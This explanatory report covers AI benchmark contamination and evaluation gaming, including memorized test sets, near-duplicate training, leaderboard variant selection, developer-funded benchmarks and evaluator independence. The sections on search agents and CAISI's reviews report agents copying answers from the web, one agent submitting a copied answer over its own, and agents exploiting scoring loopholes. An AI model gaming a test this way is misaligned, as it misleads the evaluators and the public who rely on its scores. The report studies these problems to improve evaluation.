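Nobody knows how a contaminated commercial model would have scored without the contamination, so researchers measure the effect by contaminating models on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models were tiny by commercial standards, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

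With ten or fewer copies of MATH in their training data, the models scored about as poorly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped. A hundred copies contain about 140 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so the test made up 2% of its training data. A developer is unlikely to collect that much of one test by accident. But nearly all the models trained with even one copy predicted the text of the solutions better than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated any amount of training on uncontaminated data would allow.

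The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell to practically zero, no matter how many copies were in the training data.

Randomness also disrupted the models' recall of memorized solutions. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Recall of long solutions suffered most because one wrong token can stop the model from reciting the rest. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will recite a 20-token solution perfectly 82% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

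*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of contamination on larger models, with 7 billion and 31 billion parameters. Singh invented 2,048 programming tasks, each with a code and four possible answers. Nothing in a task revealed the right answer, so a model could learn it only from a private record that linked the code to the answer. One version of each model trained on the records for half the tasks and another version on the records for the other half, so exactly one of the two had trained on the answer to any given task.

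Seeing the answer 64 times in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25%, the rate for guessing. The gain survived when Singh reworded the tasks, in apparent contradiction to the MATH experiment. However, the reworded tasks kept the same link between code and answer, so a model that had memorized the answer to task 417 didn't need to recognize the wording.

### Better scores on questions the model never saw

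In both experiments, contamination means memorizing particular answers. The study by Spiesberger and colleagues suggests that evaluators cannot solve the problem just by writing new questions of the same kind and keeping them secret, which would be enough if models only memorized answers.

The researchers first studied Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They searched a 1% sample of the text from its initial training and all the material from its later training. They found near-duplicates for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming. The true figure for CodeForces is probably higher, since they searched so little of the initial text. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers have written that function many times, so guarding the test's answer key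 would not have kept solutions out of the training data.

The researchers then trained Olmo 3 further on copies or near-duplicates of half the questions from each of three tests, and tested it on both halves. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Ranges cover different ways of making the near-duplicates.

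| Test | Training material | Questions it trained on | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 |
| MuSR | Near-duplicates | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Near-duplicates | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 |
| MBPP | Near-duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 |

On MuSR, it made no difference whether the model had trained on a question or only on others like it. On MBPP, exact copies mostly taught the model those particular answers, while near-duplicates of half the test helped almost equally with both halves. The ZebraLogic result is harder to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data contained about half of that test, word for word.

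These gains probably don't contradict the MATH experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could solve almost none of the problems to begin with, so they could score only by reciting memorized solutions. Olmo 3 already answered 66% of the MuSR questions correctly and could build on what it knew. Its training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the MuSR gain may come from imitating that model's method, since training on a better model's reasoning produced larger gains.

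A second experiment used a more realistic rate of near-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were near-duplicates of any given MBPP problem. To reproduce that rate, they took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with near-duplicates of 125 MuSR questions, four for each. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models trained without near-duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without near-duplicates got worse during training. The rate was realistic only for a test as ordinary as MBPP. The researchers found no near-duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched.

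They call the result shallow generalization, meaning that a model improves on the whole test but not on related ones. The evidence that models don't improve on related tests is weak. Olmo 3 did not improve on a separate set of detective puzzles, but it scored only 28% on them when guessing would give about 24%, so they may have been too hard for it. After training on near-duplicates of MBPP, it did improve on another Python test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, so it may have become a better programmer.

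If the finding holds, a secret test can give inflated scores even when nobody has leaked the questions. Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 new murder mysteries in the style of MuSR and keeps them secret. A model trained on thousands of similar mysteries will score high on them, and will score high again on a final holdout set of more mysteries. The score will be accurate for murder mysteries but will mislead anyone who takes it as a measure of general reasoning.

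This is the best argument from contamination research for having outsiders invent new kinds of test, as SAIL-ON did when it changed the rules of Monopoly. A developer can't collect near-duplicates of a problem if nobody outside the evaluation team knows what kind of problem it is. The advantage lasts only until the evaluator describes the test, so publishing a private test's design has a drawback as well as the benefits described earlier. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend an easier precaution, reporting each score alongside one from a different test of the same ability. None of this matters much to a customer who only wants basic Python functions, because the model needed practice on exactly those functions.

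### GSM1k and what came after

GSM8K is a public test of school mathematics problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote a new test in the same style, GSM1k, and gave both to the same models. A model that had memorized GSM8K should do worse on the new questions, and some models did. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

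Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, made a similar comparison for 47 public models on four tests, including GSM8K, using reworded questions. They first tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions scored 19 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded version, after an adjustment for changes in difficulty. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage.

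Among the public models, the typical advantage was zero and the largest was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. No model moved more than three places when ranked by its score on the reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts. Their figures fit the simpler explanation equally well, that most of these models had memorized little.

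Those models date from around 2024, and a newer comparison had a different result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote the next questions from the same test, in order, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and its reference answer exactly, apart from spacing and capitalization.

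ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of the programs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 0.8% and 9%. The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points.

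The adjustment can understate a model's ability, because the model may be able to solve problems that it has also memorized. It cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, and the model's real ability in school mathematics is almost certainly much better than that. But the method also misses questions that a model remembers but did not recite. The safest conclusion is that some current models have memorized far more of the public tests than others, so rankings on those tests can be wrong.

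Comparing original with reworded questions can also miss contamination. Xiao and Cheng's method failed to flag models that had trained on the reworded versions, although a comparison with newly written questions showed an advantage of 33 points. *CleanScore* (2026) estimates that comparisons between original and reworded questions miss between about half and all of the effect of contamination.

New questions like those in GSM1k are a better check, but they may also miss some effects of training on test material. If training on near-duplicates raises scores on unseen questions of the same type, as it did with MuSR, a model will do well on both the old test and the new one. Equal scores on GSM8K and GSM1k would therefore suggest that a model has not memorized the answers, but would not show how well it handles other kinds of mathematics.

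### Remembering the repair

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that programmers reported and later fixed in a public Python project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its revised code passes tests it has not seen. The original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

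OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task over 15 turns, varying the approach. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem description and the exact code fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced details of the original code changes, but the prompts in those examples included a hint about the problem. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorized, so its audit can't show how much the scores were inflated.

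Flaws in the test made memorization more useful. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that one of its earlier models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that had memorized the name could pass such a task, even though a good programmer who had not seen the repair would fail it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the software version that introduced it.

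Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on scores in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the software. They renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code, rewrote some of it and reworded the problem descriptions, without changing what the programs did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. The largest drop was for a model they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the descriptions had almost no effect.

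A disguise might make the work harder, so Chen and colleagues also tried it on 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On the older tasks, the disguise had reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it. The disguise also kept the models from using legitimate knowledge of the software. A programmer who has used the Django web framework for years finds things in it faster than a newcomer does. The drop in scores therefore probably overstates how much the models gained from remembering the repairs themselves.

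OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a cleaned version with 642 tasks and turns off agents' web tools. Some models that anyone can download already solve more than 95% of the tasks, so most of the tasks no longer distinguish the best models.

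Hiding the scoring rules during a test doesn't help if a model has already learned them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents do computer tasks and hidden tests check the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden requirements on nine of 63 tasks, though they weren't in its instructions or anything else it had seen during the task. The previous version, Kimi K3, did so on one. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some of the requirements may have been good guesses. In one task, for instance, the model stated the vocal ranges that the tests would accept for a four-part chorale, but music textbooks give similar ranges.

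### Looking up the answer

Han and colleagues studied the company Perplexity's three search agents, which read web pages before answering. They checked the logs for copies of the test questions on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects, each agent found a copy with the answers for about 3% of the questions. In one case, an agent had worked out its own answer but submitted the one from the website.

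Those questions might have been unusually easy, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, and about 3% of all questions were affected, the leak added about 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 points to the overall score, which matters only when the leading systems' scores are very close. But blocking Hugging Face doesn't remove copies on other websites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened Hugging Face pages, possibly because their search tools could not read them.

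The problem is worse for older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers on any website, using a language model to judge whether a page revealed the answer. On MedMCQA, a medical test from 2022, their main agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Exam-preparation sites and forums copy such questions freely. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical test, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and its answer. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

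Government evaluators have had the same problem. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reviews the logs of CAISI's own tests. Models succeeded by finding the solution online in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles, and by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. NIST traced three Cybench cases to GPT-5, one to OpenAI's o3 and none to the other models it tested. CAISI's independence did not prevent these lookups, but a developer would have had less reason to search for them and publish the count.

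### Why the effect is sometimes small

Contamination does not always raise scores. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) used a model built to track what language models learn from each year's web text. If copies of a test spread across the web after its release, training on text from later years should make the model assign a higher probability to the right answers. The researchers found no such increase. They also searched 55 billion tokens of web text and found overlaps with only 2% to 3% of the test questions. Most of the matches came from pages that the question writers had drawn on, such as WikiHow articles, rather than answer keys. The search covered only a sample of the text, so it could have missed some copies.

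Models can also forget test material they have trained on. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that even 12 repetitions of a test question can have no significant effect if the model trains on enough other text. In one experiment, a small model gained a clear advantage on the leaked questions, then lost it completely after further training on new text. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the MATH copies.

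How much scores rise depends first on the test's share of the training data and on how much new text the model is trained on afterward. Ten copies of a test matter less among trillions of tokens than among billions. Near-duplicates of test questions raise scores more in the last stage of training than the same number would at the start, because little text follows to dilute them. Models memorize short answers more easily than long solutions. When a test's questions resemble each other, training on any of them helps with the rest. Contamination raises scores little if the model could already answer the questions, but a great deal if a faulty test requires details that nobody could work out.

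An evaluator can keep questions secret, vary their style and block web access during the test, but only the developer can control what else is in the training data and when the model sees it. Checking that data for near-duplicates of test questions therefore requires the developer's cooperation, which very strict separation would make harder to get. Spiesberger and colleagues could find near-duplicates in Olmo 3's training data only because its developers had published it.

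## Which kinds of gaming survive an independent evaluator?

Several of the best-documented cases of gaming in AI happened on tests run by someone other than the developer. An independent evaluator stops developers from grading their own answers. But a developer can still submit more often than the rules allow or publish only its best result, and some developers have funded a test and seen its questions. Government research programs prevent some of this gaming better than commercial leaderboards do, because contracts and sealed software give the evaluator more control, though these programs also have a sponsor who wants them to succeed.

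### Baidu's thirty accounts

The ImageNet pictures that Recht and colleagues rebuilt had public answers, but the annual ImageNet contest also used a separate test of 100,000 pictures, and its organizers kept those answers on their own server. Each team could submit twice a week. ImageNet (2015) told participants that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, when the rules allowed about 48 submissions. The team made more than 40 of its submissions during five days in March.

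Baidu announced a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). The test's organizers warned that a team with extra submissions can pick whichever of many similar systems happened to score best and use the test scores to guide its later research.

The effect of luck is easy to estimate. If a system's true error rate is 4.6%, its score on 100,000 pictures varies with a standard deviation of √(0.046 × 0.954 / 100,000) = 0.066 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good systems with independent errors would score about 0.18 points better than its true rate, and the best of 48 about 0.15 points better. Luck from the extra submissions would therefore have added about 0.03 points, a small part of Baidu's 0.2-point lead over Google. The team may have gained more from what it learned from the scores, but nobody can calculate that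 gain from the number of submissions.

The organizers told Baidu that its results were not comparable with other teams' and asked it to stay out of the contest for 12 months. The team leader, Ren Wu, signed an apology for exceeding the limit. After an internal inquiry, Baidu dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

TrojAI's performers could submit about twice a day, more often than Baidu did. NIST could allow this because all the performers had the same limit and would be tested on a holdout set at the end. A final holdout would have been the best remedy for ImageNet too, since it works even if the organizers never notice the extra accounts. Government programs are less exposed to cheating through extra accounts because their organizers know who the performers are, and a performer that opened false accounts would risk losing its contract, a heavier penalty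 than a one-year ban from a competition.

### The best of 27 variants

On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from their match results. If one model's score is d points above another's, it should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. The expected win rate is 64% with a 100-point lead and 51.6% with an 11-point lead.

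Developers don't write the questions or cast the votes on the Arena leaderboard, but they can enter many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 unnamed variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Arena let developers keep these scores private, so a company could release the variant with the highest score and never mention the others. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

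Arena disputes the paper's estimate of how much testing multiple variants raises a score. The paper's simulations give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which cannot both be right. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise, but a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would therefore score about 21 points too high on average.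 This is twice Arena's figure and far below the paper's. More votes per variant would reduce it.

Arena also argued that luck disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. That is true of luck, but it happens slowly if the old votes still count. If a variant gained 20 points by luck on its first 2,000 votes, another 2,000 would only cut the error to 10.

New votes can't correct for over-specialization, though. Some variants really do please Arena's visitors more, and later visitors will probably like them for the same reasons. Arena considers this a benefit, because it helps developers find their best models. But the model that does best on Arena may not be the one customers get. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.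 Arena then added the version the public could download.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena has only partly adopted these proposals. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately. If a model was tested before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that launches a model on Arena first must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

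A performer in a government program can't hide a bad score from its sponsor, because the evaluator produces the score and keeps it. The public is less well protected, because an agency can publicize the rounds that went well and say little about the rest, much as a company can with its variants.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test. In November 2024, the research organization Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had access to the problems and their solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known that an AI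 company was paying. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was only verbal.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It also prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that OpenAI would still own these problems and see the questions. His objection is reasonable, since a company that has the questions can pay a mathematician to answer them.

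OpenAI said that o3 could solve 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch's own test in April 2025 put the figure at about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). For o3-mini, a smaller model, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives OpenAI's figure as 32% and Epoch's as 11%.

These gaps are poor evidence that OpenAI misused its access. A model that had memorized the solutions would have done well in Epoch's test too, because most of the problems were the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the gaps may instead have arisen because OpenAI gave the model better tools or more computing time, or used a different selection of problems. On the science test GPQA, Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own.

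The held-out problems are a better check. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. The table uses results from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
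| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

If access had helped, the models should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on them in Tiers 1–3, but not by a statistically significant margin. On Tier 4, both models did much worse on them than on the held-out problems, which may have happened to be easier. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, chance alone can produce a gap of about 15 points, so the comparison is too weak to detect a modest benefit from access.

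OpenAI's ownership also made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, because Epoch AI could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. In June 2026 Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The results in the table are from the earlier version.

### A sponsor who wants good news

Government programs are much less exposed to the FrontierMath problem because a DARPA performer doesn't pay for its own test, and conflict-of-interest rules would require it to disclose the arrangement if it did. But the program manager who pays the evaluator has usually spent years on the program and would like to report that it worked.

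A program manager can influence the outcome of an evaluation without changing any scores, because the manager approves the metric, sets the passing mark and decides whether a difficult test goes ahead. In DARPA's explainable AI program, the evaluator was independent of the teams, but the program's managers could still drop the common test problems it was supposed to run. They may well have been right to drop them, but they also helped write the later account that defended the decision.

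Sponsors also have reasons to want accurate results. A manager deciding which teams to keep funding needs to know which systems work, so a sponsor's interest in favorable results probably threatens the verdict on a whole program more than the ranking of teams within it. Even so, an agency can admit that a program failed, as DARPA did when it ended its first speech understanding program. Nobody seems to have measured how much the sponsor's interest affects results.

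One remedy is for the agency to publish the tests and passing marks before the program starts, so that outsiders would notice if it later made them easier. Another is to pay the evaluator from a budget that the program manager doesn't control. Commercial leaderboards have a similar conflict, because they depend on developers to supply models that visitors want to try.

### Questions that reach the company's computers

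When a model runs on a company's computers, the company can record the questions an evaluator sends to the model, as Truong and colleagues pointed out. Epoch ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Its usual connection kept timing out, so its staff ran the test by hand on the ChatGPT website. The 20 problems Epoch was withholding from OpenAI passed through OpenAI's computers, though without their solutions. There is no sign that OpenAI used the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro, which Epoch tested later, solved 11 of the 20, only one more than GPT-5.2 Pro.

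Developers routinely receive test questions on Chatbot Arena. A developer that runs its own model gets every question visitors ask that model, so entering more variants brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. Arena also has a policy of sharing conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve.

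This data can be valuable. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. As the share of examples from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other kinds of task. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how human visitors would vote. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but Olmo 3 also improved on new questions of a type it had practiced.

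An evaluator can keep a developer from exploiting leaked test questions by writing new questions for every test or by running the model on the evaluator's own computers. Government programs that use sealed submissions already prevent such leaks, because the submitted software cannot send the questions anywhere. But a government evaluator testing a commercial language model runs the same risk of leaking questions as any other evaluator, unless the developer hands over the model.

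### Agents that cheat on the test

An AI system can game a test without any help from its developer. For example, an agent that can write and run programs may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. This can happen no matter who employs the evaluator, because the fault is in the test.

Hamin and Edelman found that some agents in CAISI's tests looked up answers online and others exploited gaps in how a task or its scoring worked. NIST explains that agents are especially hard to test because the tools they need for a task also give them unintended ways to pass it.

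CAISI found the cases by having an AI tool search its records of past tests. Reading a sample by hand would probably not have been enough. If an agent cheats in 3 runs out of 1,000, a person reading 100 random records has a 74% chance of seeing no cheating, and would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance of finding a case. NIST therefore encourages other evaluators to consider such tools and to say how they reviewed their records. It also advises them to fix loopholes in the tasks and to tell the agent clearly what it may not do. Clear rules also make tests fairer, since without them one model may search the web as a legitimate step while another avoids doing so.

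Older government tests were at little risk from this kind of gaming. A speech recognizer only produces a transcript, and SAIL-ON's Monopoly agents could do little more than play and report changes. Programs that now test agents with real tools are about as exposed as commercial leaderboards. When they run the systems themselves, though, they have the advantage of holding the complete record of what each agent did. The operators of a leaderboard that accepts scores from developers may never see that record.

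### Evidence that the company can remove

An independent evaluator may also depend on the developer for information. In the fall of 2026, the research group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

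Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, and METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk.

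Readers still can't check much of the argument. The main public measurement is a benchmark index that grew 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Someone with only these figures could reasonably conclude that the acceleration was small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the pace can continue.

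METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures don't replace the evidence, but they let readers tell whether a report has serious gaps. The equivalent statement in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, was that no removed information had been important to the conclusions except where noted.

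Some of METR's work depends on developers even more. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. METR disclosed all this, but an evaluator in that position would struggle to notice if the company had left something out.

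METR's dependence on Anthropic for access has not kept it from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator worried about losing access would have had a reason to leave that out.

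Performers in programs like TrojAI have much less power over the evaluator. They have to submit working software to stay in the program, and the evaluator doesn't need their permission to report a bad score to the sponsor. CAISI's position with commercial developers is closer to METR's. It gets early access to models through agreements with the companies, including those it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Unlike private evaluators, a government can demand the evidence. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full METR report.
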